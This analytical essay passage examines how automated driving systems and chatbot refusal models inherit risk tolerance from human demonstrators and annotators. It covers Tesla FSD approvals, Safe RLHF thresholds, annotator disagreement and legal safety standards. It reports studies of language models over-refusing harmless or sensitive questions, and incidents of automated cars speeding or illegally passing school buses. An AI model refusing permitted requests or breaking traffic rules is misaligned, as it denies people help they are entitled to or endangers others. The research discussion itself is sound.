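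Many European drivers speed. Conclusions from a 2020 seminar, published by the Global Road Safety Facility (2023), put the rate of speeding at 35% to 75% on urban roads and 9% to 63% on rural roads, depending on the country. They also cite an estimate by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, that lowering the average speed on all EU roads by 1 km/h could save around 2,000 lives a year. Cars that match the traffic around them will do little to lower that average, while cars that obey the limit would lower it both by driving more slowly themselves and by slowing anyone stuck behind them. Tesla describes this second effect as disruption.

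### The dispute over approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave FSD its first European approval in April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of testing, including over 1,000 of the authority's own test runs. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometers of European driving and compared cars using FSD with recent Teslas that did not have it. RDW concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, mainly because the system monitors the driver continuously and strictly. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands without what RDW considered a relevant incident, and Tesla had to report on the system monthly instead of annually.

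RDW also stressed that the driver must always remain in control, and that the European software differs from the American version. These are good reasons to think a person will often catch the system's mistakes. They are less relevant to speeding, because an attentive driver who has chosen a margin above the limit sees no mistake to correct. RDW doesn't discuss the speed functions in either of its explanations.

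According to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval after independent researchers said Tesla had given RDW misleading safety figures. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. This makes independent tests more valuable, though it doesn't show that RDW gave in or that its own tests were wrong.

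In one such test in September, a Belgian road-safety institute drove a Tesla with FSD around Brussels. It found that the car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and tried to overtake cyclists where this was illegal (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*).

The speeding could have come from the driver's chosen margin, a misread sign, or the system's adjustment to traffic. The attempts to pass cyclists are harder to attribute to a speed setting. They may reflect what human drivers do on such streets, although a failure to recognize the road markings or signs would look the same. To tell these explanations apart, testers could drive the same streets again with the margin set to zero, no other traffic, and signs that the system is confirmed to have read. If the car still sped or tried to pass, a learned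 habit would become the more likely explanation.

Later that month, ETSC (2026) called on the European Commission and the member states to reject both speed functions, arguing that the offset breaches UN and EU rules. If those rules require an assistance system to respect the speed limit, the objection holds even when the car is going no faster than the traffic around it.

Traficom was more sympathetic to the system as a whole. It thought FSD often makes safer decisions than a human driver and could reduce accidents caused by human error. But it noted that the offset also lets drivers speed deliberately. "Speeding is very common in Finland," said its specialist Jukka Juhola, who expected it might be very common with FSD too. Traficom also said that a deep learning system may struggle in situations it has not been trained for, including when a driver's settings make the car go unusually fast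 for the conditions.

The German transport ministry accepts that slightly exceeding the speed limit can sometimes help traffic flow, but as a compromise it supports approval only with a margin of at most 10% (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum margin from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). The margin now also returns to zero whenever the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. San Vicente's *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (2026) reports that drivers must also keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

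In a 30 km/h zone, the old margin allowed up to 45 km/h and the new one allows 33. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car using the full margin used to need 2.25 times its braking distance from 30 km/h, and now needs 1.21 times that distance. The smaller margin has a drawback in the situation Tesla warned about. If the system has the limit as 50 km/h on a road where it is really 100, a 10% margin lets the car reach only 55 km/h, and the driver has to press the accelerator or take over.

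Tesla could make this change quickly because the margin is a number that engineers set on top of the learned driving. RDW found that the change would not affect how the system otherwise drives and saw no need to amend its approval. No equivalent number controls how the network behaves around a cyclist. Tesla would probably have to train the network further or add a separate rule to change that behavior, and then test it again.

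EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports that Finland accepted the Dutch approval a week after the cut. The vote on EU-wide approval is due on December 15, 2026. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, previously one of the most vocal critics, now intends to vote in favor. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the Commission still wants further safety changes before approval. Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving because critics thought the old name misled drivers about what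 it could do.

The vote affects more than one company because, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, the Commission must take steps to adapt the general rules if the member states authorize the exemption. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology the exemption covers. If that includes adjusting speed to traffic, many cars on the same road could be matching their speed to each other's. A rule that each car should stay near the median speed would then keep their speeds similar but would not bring them back to the speed limit.

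### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, changed how its cars drive in 2025. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, told the *Wall Street Journal* late that year that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because its streets get so busy. The earlier cars had a reputation for being polite and hesitant, and a car that waits too long for a gap can block an intersection or tempt the drivers behind it into risky maneuvers.

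This resembles Tesla's argument that a car should fit in with the traffic around it. But Waymo publicly described the change as its own decision. It could have kept its cars as timid as before, with slower trips and more obstructed traffic. Waymo judged that the benefits of a bolder style outweighed whatever risk came with it, and it has a commercial interest in that judgment because passengers pay for the trips. Human drivers may have shown what assertive driving looks like, but they did not decide how assertive the cars should be.

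People have since paid closer attention to the cars' mistakes. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because nobody was driving. The next month, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. Waymo said the bus's lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's position. The Austin school district then counted 19 times that Waymos had illegally passed its buses since the start of the school year, including several after Waymo had updated the software to prevent this. In December, Waymo announced a recall to correct the problem.

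These incidents don't establish that the new style was to blame. The U-turn could have come from a misread sign, and a car that fails to recognize a stopped school bus may pass it even if it drives cautiously. Comparing the old and new software on the same recorded situations would be more informative, because any difference would come from the software. It would also show how large the change was. Regulators can't measure "confidently assertive" the way they can check whether a car stays within 10% of a speed limit.

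## Whose judgment a refusal model learns

Drivers whose recordings train a driving model run the risks themselves, but when annotators misjudge a reply for a refusal model, the harm falls on the person who asked the question or on somebody that person might hurt. Annotators' labels therefore reflect how much risk they would accept on other people's behalf, and what the model learns from those labels depends on choices by several other people.

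### From a judgment to a refusal

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A full answer could prevent an accident. Much more rarely, it could help someone cause one. Whether the chatbot answers depends on at least six earlier steps:

| Step | What it settles | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Which harms count, and how likely they must be | The developer's policy staff |
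| Labels or comparisons | Whether a reply is too dangerous, or worse than another | Annotators |
| Aggregation | How many annotators must object | Researchers |
| Reward or cost model | How to score replies that nobody judged | Nobody directly, because the network extrapolates |
| Training | Which requests the model practices on, and how much helpfulness counts | Researchers |
| Threshold | How high the cost may be | Researchers |

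The annotators' own risk tolerance affects only one step, and even there the developer restricts it. For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues tested about 200 candidates against their answer key and kept the 70 who matched it at least 90% of the time. A candidate who worried much more or much less than the researchers about drugs or insults would probably not have been hired. The researchers also checked at least a tenth of every batch of labels, and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of what they checked.

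The labels may still reflect much of the annotators' own judgment, because the annotators agreed on safety only about 67% of the time. Two people who each match the same answer key on 90% of items must agree with each other on at least 80%, so the researchers were probably approving some labels they would not have chosen themselves, or checking easier items.

Annotators' instructions can matter as much as who the annotators are. Dai and colleagues' fourteen categories of harm include controversial topics and politics alongside terrorism and organized crime. An annotator may therefore have to mark a balanced answer about an election unsafe, even if they see nothing dangerous in it.

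### What a comparison records

Developers often ask annotators which of two replies is better, rather than whether a reply is acceptable. To turn the answers into scores, they usually rely on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each reply a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Rearranging this gives the gap between the two scores:

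r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose reply A names the cleaning products and reply B only tells the parent to read the labels. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The gap is the same whether the other 30% were unsure or were convinced that A would get someone hurt, because annotators can't express how strongly they feel in a comparison, or give reasons. The 30% may have a lower risk tolerance than the rest, know of a danger that the others missed, or have misread the question.

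Developers can sometimes tell whether annotators are wavering or divided by collecting more comparisons. Suppose reply C refuses outright, and 70% of annotators prefer B to C. The two gaps add up to 1.69, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 84% will prefer A to C. That is about right if every annotator wavers a little. But if 70% firmly want as much information as possible and 30% firmly want as little as possible, only 70% will prefer A to C. If the developer still gives each reply a single score, the scores will be a compromise that describes neither group.

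### How many objections make a reply unsafe

Developers who collect labels have to combine them, and majority vote is the usual method. Suppose 30% of a population would call reply A unsafe. If five people drawn at random judge it, the chance that at least three of them object is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

If one objection out of five is enough to label a request unsafe, the chance of that label is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. Depending on the rule, which none of the five people chose, the same opinions produce an unsafe label 16% or 83% of the time.

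Hiring more annotators makes the minority's opinion less likely to prevail under majority vote. With 101 annotators, the chance of a majority against reply A is close to zero. That is an improvement if the 30% are mistaken, but a loss if they have noticed a real danger.

### Where the threshold in Safe RLHF comes from

When annotators give one overall preference, each privately weighs helpfulness against harm, so their risk attitude goes into the label. Safe RLHF (2023) separated the two judgments, which made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single preference. The separation also left the researchers to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

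The annotators' labels set the zero point of the cost scale. Dai and colleagues train the cost model C partly on harmlessness rankings, which only put replies in order, and partly on the safe and unsafe labels, using the assumption that

P(unsafe label for reply y) = e^C(y) / (e^C(y) + 1)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with y compared to an imaginary reply that lies exactly on the boundary and costs zero. A reply that annotators would call unsafe half the time has a cost of zero. One that 30% would call unsafe has a cost of ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. (The rankings also affect the scores, so in practice these are only approximate odds.)

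The researchers then limited the model's average cost on this scale. The limit was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the second and third. A cost of −3 corresponds to about a 5% chance of an unsafe label. Reply A, at −0.85, is within the first limit but exceeds the second, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Dai and colleagues list the threshold in a table of training settings, alongside the learning rates.

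The limit applies to the average cost, so a reply with a cost of +6, which almost every annotator would call unsafe, is acceptable if nine others each have a cost of −4. Chittepu and colleagues describe two later methods that change the form of the limit. One adds a high-confidence guarantee, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs, which makes it harder to offset a terrible reply with harmless ones. But the value of a guarantee about costs still depends on the quality of the judgments that the cost model learned from.

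*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues against learning costs from comparisons at all, because the cost model has to score one reply as more costly even when both are harmless. Its examples include a harmless reply that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe. Such false alarms are avoidable, since two harmless replies can have costs of −5 and −2, both on the safe side of zero, and the safety labels are meant to keep them there. But choosing the reply at −2 over the one at −5 still raises the average cost, so training still discourages it.

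On a set of test questions, Safe RLHF cut the share of replies that the annotators judged harmful from 53% for the original model to 2.5% after the third round.

### How much annotators disagree

Most datasets have only three to five annotators per item, which is too few to distinguish a minority opinion from a careless mistake. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers from twelve groups defined by age and race, and asked all of them to judge the same 350 conversations. In each one, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any question counted as that annotator judging the conversation unsafe.

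Aroyo and colleagues discarded the work of 19 annotators for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This is sensible quality control, but it could also exclude someone who sincerely thought none of the conversations was dangerous. Of the remaining judgments, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

In-house safety experts, who write the guidelines for annotators, also labeled the conversations. They disagreed with the majority of the annotators on 34% of them. In 30% of all the conversations only the experts saw a problem, and in 4% only the majority did. A refusal model that reproduced the experts' labels would therefore treat 26 percentage points more of the conversations as unsafe than one that reproduced the majority's. As with the workers in the alley, the record doesn't show whether the experts are more cautious, recognize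 dangers that other people overlook, or simply know the company's rules better.

The demographic findings mostly concern how much people in the same group agree with one another. Latino annotators agreed most on one measure, and white annotators agreed most on two others, on which multiracial annotators agreed least. These results don't show which group is strictest. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compares the labels themselves, for social media posts about US elections, and finds that annotators' backgrounds usually made only a small difference. The largest difference was between people of different political ideologies when they decided whether a post was speculation, with a strength of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. For hate speech the figure was 0.17. On material like this, a more balanced panel would probably change the labels only modestly.

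### Error, ambiguous rules and different values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement among annotators, and each calls for a different remedy. If annotators misunderstand the task, they need better training. If the rules are ambiguous, the developer should clarify them. If annotators have different values, someone has to decide whose values should count.

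Annotators' own explanations are expensive to collect and often unreliable, so Oesterling and colleagues infer each person's rules from the labels they assign. They use a language model to compile a list of several hundred concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and record which ones occur in each text. They then fit a simple rule that predicts one annotator's labels from those concepts. A text counts as safe unless the concepts in it provide enough evidence of harm. These "annotator policy models" correctly predicted 71% to 91% of labels in tests on two datasets.

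Oesterling and colleagues also checked whether the method could detect a difference they had created. They instructed the language model GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. As expected, the rules fitted to the first run relied on drugs, and those fitted to the second relied on weapons.

They then applied the method to the annotators in the DICES dataset and compared each person's rules with the experts'. Some annotators had mistakenly marked conversations as unsafe because the user was offensive, although the task was to judge the chatbot's last reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't make clear whether either was acceptable.

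Oesterling and colleagues illustrate differences in values by comparing the majority opinions of different groups. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat, a chatbot replied kindly and then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. College graduates objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which looked like medical advice, but people with no more than a high school education did not.

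Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between ambiguous rules and different values is blurry. A rule that chatbots must contradict false claims would settle the flat-Earth case, but whoever wrote it would be siding with the Millennials. The researchers' evidence on groups is also weaker than their evidence on the method, since some of the rules are based on one or two conversations. They used all 123 annotators, including the 19 whose work Aroyo and colleagues had discarded, so some of the errors may come from people who weren't paying attention. The paper gives examples of the three causes of disagreement but no estimate of how much each one explains.

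Most groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority considered safe, and a model trained on majority labels would not reflect those objections. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. Adding rules can only make the model stricter, so it doesn't help a group that already finds the majority too strict.

### When the annotators are experts

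A developer might hope to avoid these disputes by hiring specialists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used eight five-point scales to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They had first practiced together and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session.

Jafari and colleagues measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, and by a common standard anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies to people with ADHD.

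The least reliable scale concerned whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave a reply high marks only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if a reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested seeing a professional. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's opinion and doesn't show that one added sentence might have satisfied both.

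Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different values, which better measurement can't reconcile. On this scale, though, the disagreement seems to come partly from an ambiguous rubric. If the rubric had specified whether a reply must mention that it comes from an AI, the scores would probably have been much closer. Whoever wrote the rubric would then have settled that question instead of the psychiatrists.

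The low figures may also exaggerate the disagreement. The psychiatrists' average ratings were between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5, so many replies may have been about equally good. When replies differ little in quality, even small disagreements make reliability look poor.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives higher figures for a simpler question. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. In roughly one case out of four, whether a clinician approves of a reply therefore depends on which clinician OpenAI asks. Some of the agreement is also luck, since two clinicians who each approved of 70% of replies at random would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair".

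### Refusing too much and missing danger

A refusal model can fail by declining harmless requests (over-refusal) or by answering when it shouldn't. Annotators who judge only safety have little reason to approve a borderline reply, because they never meet the person who goes without an answer.

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Models that had gone through instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests, refused 23.9% of questions about sensitive subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of harmless ones, such as how important family is. For one model, OLMo-32B, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36% over three successive stages of training. The models refused questions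 about Palestine most often, although the answers they did give were closer to the survey results than for any other country.

Some of these refusals are defensible, since a developer may not want a chatbot to give its own opinion on religion. But Zahraei and colleagues also asked how an average person from each country would answer, which is a question of fact. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones, so safety training doesn't have to cause over-refusal.

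Over-refusal also seems to concentrate around sensitive subjects. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found only one false refusal among 2,000 replies to harmless requests. Its results for 25 models also illustrate the broader problem that refusals generalize unevenly to requests unlike the training data.

Annotators can also miss dangers because they rarely see them. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intentions. An annotator who read 10,000 messages chosen at random would see about five. Developers therefore search for such cases or write them, so they can include only the warning signs they already know.

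Other dangers become visible only over a long conversation. Conversations in the DICES dataset had at most five turns, and Safe RLHF used single exchanges. An annotator who sees one reassuring reply can't tell that it is the fortieth such reply to someone whose condition is getting worse. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where the company's safeguards need strengthening. In a later post, OpenAI still describes recognizing risks that emerge gradually as a difficult, long-term challenge.

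Training reduces how often a model misses danger once the developer knows what to look for. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised the share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm from 77% to 91%. It had chosen these conversations because models tend to fail in them, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also defined what made a reply acceptable, in guides it reviewed with outside clinicians.

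### Does caution spread to other choices?

The caution of annotators who judge chatbot replies might affect how a model handles investments, even though annotators are not usually asked about them. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Before this training, the model mostly described itself as neutral about risk. Afterward it described itself as risk-averse 98% of the time and put less money into risky assets. Instructions to take more risk did not easily undo the change.

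The training may have damaged the model as well as making it cautious. Ouyang and colleagues asked it to predict companies' investment from their earnings calls. After the training, its average score was 0.001, down from 0.124, and its scores no longer predicted what the companies did. If the training had only made the model cautious, its scores should have been lower but still distinguished between companies.

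Newer studies find that language models are cautious but don't establish where the caution comes from. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments that differed in average return and in risk. All twelve were risk-averse, though to different degrees. Moving an option to another place in the menu could also change the strength of a model's preference, even though an option's position should make no difference.

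In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a certain amount and a gamble with the same average payoff. Most chose the gamble in 11% to 38% of cases, but GPT-4o mini chose it in 57%. The models gave losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times the weight of equal gains. In many experiments with people, that figure is near 2, so the models don't seem to have simply copied a typical human attitude.

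These two studies measured finished models, whose caution could come from pretraining text, annotators' judgments or something else. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares models at different stages of training. Instruction-tuned models made choices that fitted standard economic theories of risk. The choices of models trained on human preferences, and of models with neither kind of training, fitted none of the theories tested. If a model's choices follow no consistent pattern, it is hard to say that training made it more or less cautious.

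Developers can certainly change a model's risk attitude on purpose. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a description of a cautious character and trained four models to behave accordingly. The description included a formula for how much the character values an amount of money x, in dollars:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

An agent with this formula values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it would take a guaranteed $40 instead. But it still prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a guaranteed $5. Two models from Google's Gemma family learned this pattern of choices about as well as if they had been given the description, while two Qwen models learned much less of it. All four also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards, which Dhoot and colleagues had not intended to teach. Such side effects make it plausible that training on refusals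 changes a model's other choices too. The best evidence that it does is still the 2024 study of one small model.

### When models do the labeling

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, as OpenAI did with the grader in its training for GPT-5. These models get their risk tolerance partly from their instructions and partly from their own earlier training, which may have included judgments by annotators whom another company hired for another purpose.

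Oesterling and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe, and its labels changed accordingly. When instructions settle a question this clearly, the labels reflect the risk tolerance of whoever wrote the instructions.

A model's earlier training affects how it labels replies where the instructions leave room for interpretation. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. A developer's choice between two models could therefore change that share of the labels. Even models from the same company disagreed. All five were older models, including GPT-4o, and newer ones may agree more closely.

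Models also label replies differently from people, especially on questions that call for judgment. Wang and colleagues combined the labels of three models and compared them with human labels for 400 cases. The model and human labels agreed 77% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal, but only 40% of the time on how safe it was, rated from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues deliberately included many borderline cases, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

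A panel of models may also be less varied than a panel of people. If 30% of people object to the reply about cleaning products, five people chosen at random will include at least one objector 83% of the time. Five copies of one model with the same instructions will usually all give the same label, and the developer will then have no sign that anyone might object.

A developer could find out how much of a labeling model's risk tolerance comes from its earlier training by having two models label the same replies under increasingly specific instructions. Disagreements that disappear were about points the earlier instructions left open. Those that remain probably come from the models' training or from mistakes, and people would have to read the replies to tell which.

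## What standard a learned limit should meet

Even if a robot matches its operators' record exactly, or a chatbot matches its annotators' labels, the people it puts at risk could still object that nobody asked them. Anyone who sets a budget or picks demonstrators is also deciding how much risk is acceptable. Past behavior is the easiest evidence of acceptable risk to collect, but people have disagreed for half a century about how much it proves.

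### Starr's case for trusting behavior

The engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known case for relying on past behavior in the journal *Science* in 1969. He assumed that society arrives by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of an activity. If so, nobody needs to ask people what they would accept, because accident records already contain the answer. Starr compared the risk of death from various activities with an estimate of their benefit in dollars per person. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list his main conclusions:

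- The public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The risk of dying from disease seems to serve as a yardstick for judging other risks.
- The risk that people accept grows roughly with the third power of the benefit, so they accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

The first conclusion matters most for machines that learn from people. Suppose a courier willingly takes a shortcut that carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury. By Starr's ratio, bystanders who have no say would accept only a 1 in 10 million chance. A robot that learned its limit from the courier and imposed the same risk on bystanders would expose them to 1,000 times the risk they would accept.

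The exact figures are not robust. When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's own data, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones, so the ratio between the two risks changes with the benefit. The involuntary curve also had only four points. One was driving, which many people would call voluntary, and another was natural hazards, which have no benefit to plot. Otway and Cohen still thought that control over a risk is important to whether people accept it.

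Starr claimed less for his work than some of his readers did. In a 1970 letter, he wrote that he had described the historical balance between benefit and risk and had not advocated any standard. A developer who turns recorded behavior into a safety limit goes further than Starr said he had, by treating past behavior as a standard.

### What people said when researchers asked them

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues tried the alternative in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and what level of risk would be acceptable for each.

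Participants in the study by Fischhoff and colleagues generally considered current risks too high. Their estimates of existing risk also had little systematic relationship to their estimates of benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has already balanced the two. The relationship appeared only with the levels of risk they called acceptable. They did think that greater benefits justify greater risks, as Starr had said, but they didn't think existing risks followed that pattern.

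The members of one civic organization are not a representative sample, but a replication almost forty years later with a more diverse group of Americans found nearly the same ranking of risks. A more serious weakness is that people can ask for more safety in a survey without giving anything up. Someone who calls driving unacceptably dangerous may still drive to work the next day and vote against the tax that would pay for safer roads. Surveys can therefore overstate how much safety people want, while behavior can understate it when people have few good choices.

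### When behavior is good evidence

What people do shows what they find acceptable only if they knew the risk, had an alternative and would bear the harm themselves.

Otway and Cohen point out that accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but not how dangerous people thought it was. The warehouse workers who underestimated the odds of an accident in the alley never accepted the risk they ran. People probably judge common dangers better, because they hear about those accidents.

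Starr found that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more, as if the extra pay compensated them for accepting more risk. But Otway and Cohen note that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, although the smaller mines had higher accident rates. A miner in a town with one small mine may take a dangerous job at low pay because there is no other work. Starr also took the growth of car travel as a sign that people had come to accept its risk. But disposable income roughly quadrupled over a period when car travel grew about sevenfold, so people may have driven more because they could afford cars.

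The third condition fails whenever the harm falls on somebody else. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) describes an approach to liability that compares the risks people impose on each other. Two drivers on the same highway expose each other to similar danger, so each has some reason to tolerate it, but a driver endangers a pedestrian more than the pedestrian endangers the driver. The imbalance can grow when a machine takes over, because a driver who hits a truck may die, while a delivery robot with no one aboard loses only its cargo. A limit learned from people who shared the danger might be too loose for a machine that doesn't.

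Some behavior passes all three tests. If an experienced wheelchair user likes to go fast on an empty path, a powered wheelchair that learns that speed from them inherits a risk they know, chose and bear.

### When a whole trade falls behind

Courts face a similar question when a defendant says that everybody in the trade does the same. In March 1928, the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug carried a radio that could have picked up the weather warnings in time for them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios then, so the owner had followed the usual practice of the trade.

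In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with working radios, even though doing so was not common practice. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. According to Casebriefs' summary, a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and four other tugs on the route had avoided the storm because they had one.

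If custom determined legal duties, the firms in a trade could lower theirs by all neglecting the same precaution, and no owner would risk liability by being slow to adopt a better one. An algorithm trained on the voyages of 1928 would have the same weakness. It would learn that tugs normally sail without radios, and it would treat the four that sheltered from the storm as outliers.

Still, custom is useful evidence. A widespread precaution has proved workable, and people in a trade often know about costs that a judge would overlook. A court also sees the case in which something went wrong, where the missing precaution looks obvious. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* lists *Helling v. Carey* (1974) among the later decisions that cite the case. The court in *Helling* found eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although standard practice didn't require it. The test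 might have saved that patient's sight, but testing everyone costs money and produces false alarms, drawbacks that are easy to underrate with one injured patient in the courtroom.

Even in the *Hooper* case, the evidence that radios worked came from practice, though from only four tugs, a minority. Developers can use recordings in the same way, because the most careful demonstrators show what is feasible even if they are too few to affect the average.

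### Four reference populations

"As safe as a human" can mean several things. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers each injure one person per million miles. The other ten, who drink or text at the wheel, each injure 11. If they all drive the same distance, the average is two injuries per million miles, twice the rate of the typical driver. Suppose also that a driver who was always sober, attentive and skilled would injure one person every two million miles.

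| Reference population | What a car has to match | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | 2 injuries per million miles | Includes drunk and distracted drivers |
| The median of those nearby | 1 per million miles, if the drivers nearby are typical | Changes with local habits |
| A careful and competent person | 0.5 per million miles | Somebody has to define "careful" |
| Those exposed to the risk | Whatever the people who could be hurt would accept | They may disagree, and may ignore benefits to others |

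A car that injures 1.5 people per million miles meets the first standard and fails the second and third. Whether it meets the fourth depends on who is exposed and what they get in return. Passengers may accept the risk for the convenience, while children who live along the route are exposed to it and get nothing in return.

In its European speed study, Tesla used the median of the vehicles nearby. Lawmakers have mostly preferred the careful and competent driver.

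### The careful and competent driver in law

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

These aims can conflict. The car that injures 0.5 people per million miles meets the first aim. If it replaces 100 million miles of average human driving, injuries fall from 200 to 50. But if its passengers would otherwise have taken buses that cause 0.1 injuries per million passenger miles, injuries rise from 10 to 50. A car that injures 1.5 people per million miles doesn't meet the first aim, yet replacing average drivers with it would prevent 50 injuries over the same distance. The best argument for a lower standard is that the existing drivers stay on the road every year we wait for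 a better car.

In June, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. It argued that this is already higher than the average, which includes impaired and distracted drivers, that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one could delay the benefits. In an earlier call for evidence, critics had told the department that the public expects much more of a machine, as it does of trains and aircraft. The department also rejected a numerical target for now, because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets one.

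If the standard doesn't set a number, someone has to specify what a careful driver does. The draft lists ten principles, including obeying traffic law and anticipating hazards. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch authority RDW is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. This would make it easier to recruit people for a comparison, though examiners may share habits too.

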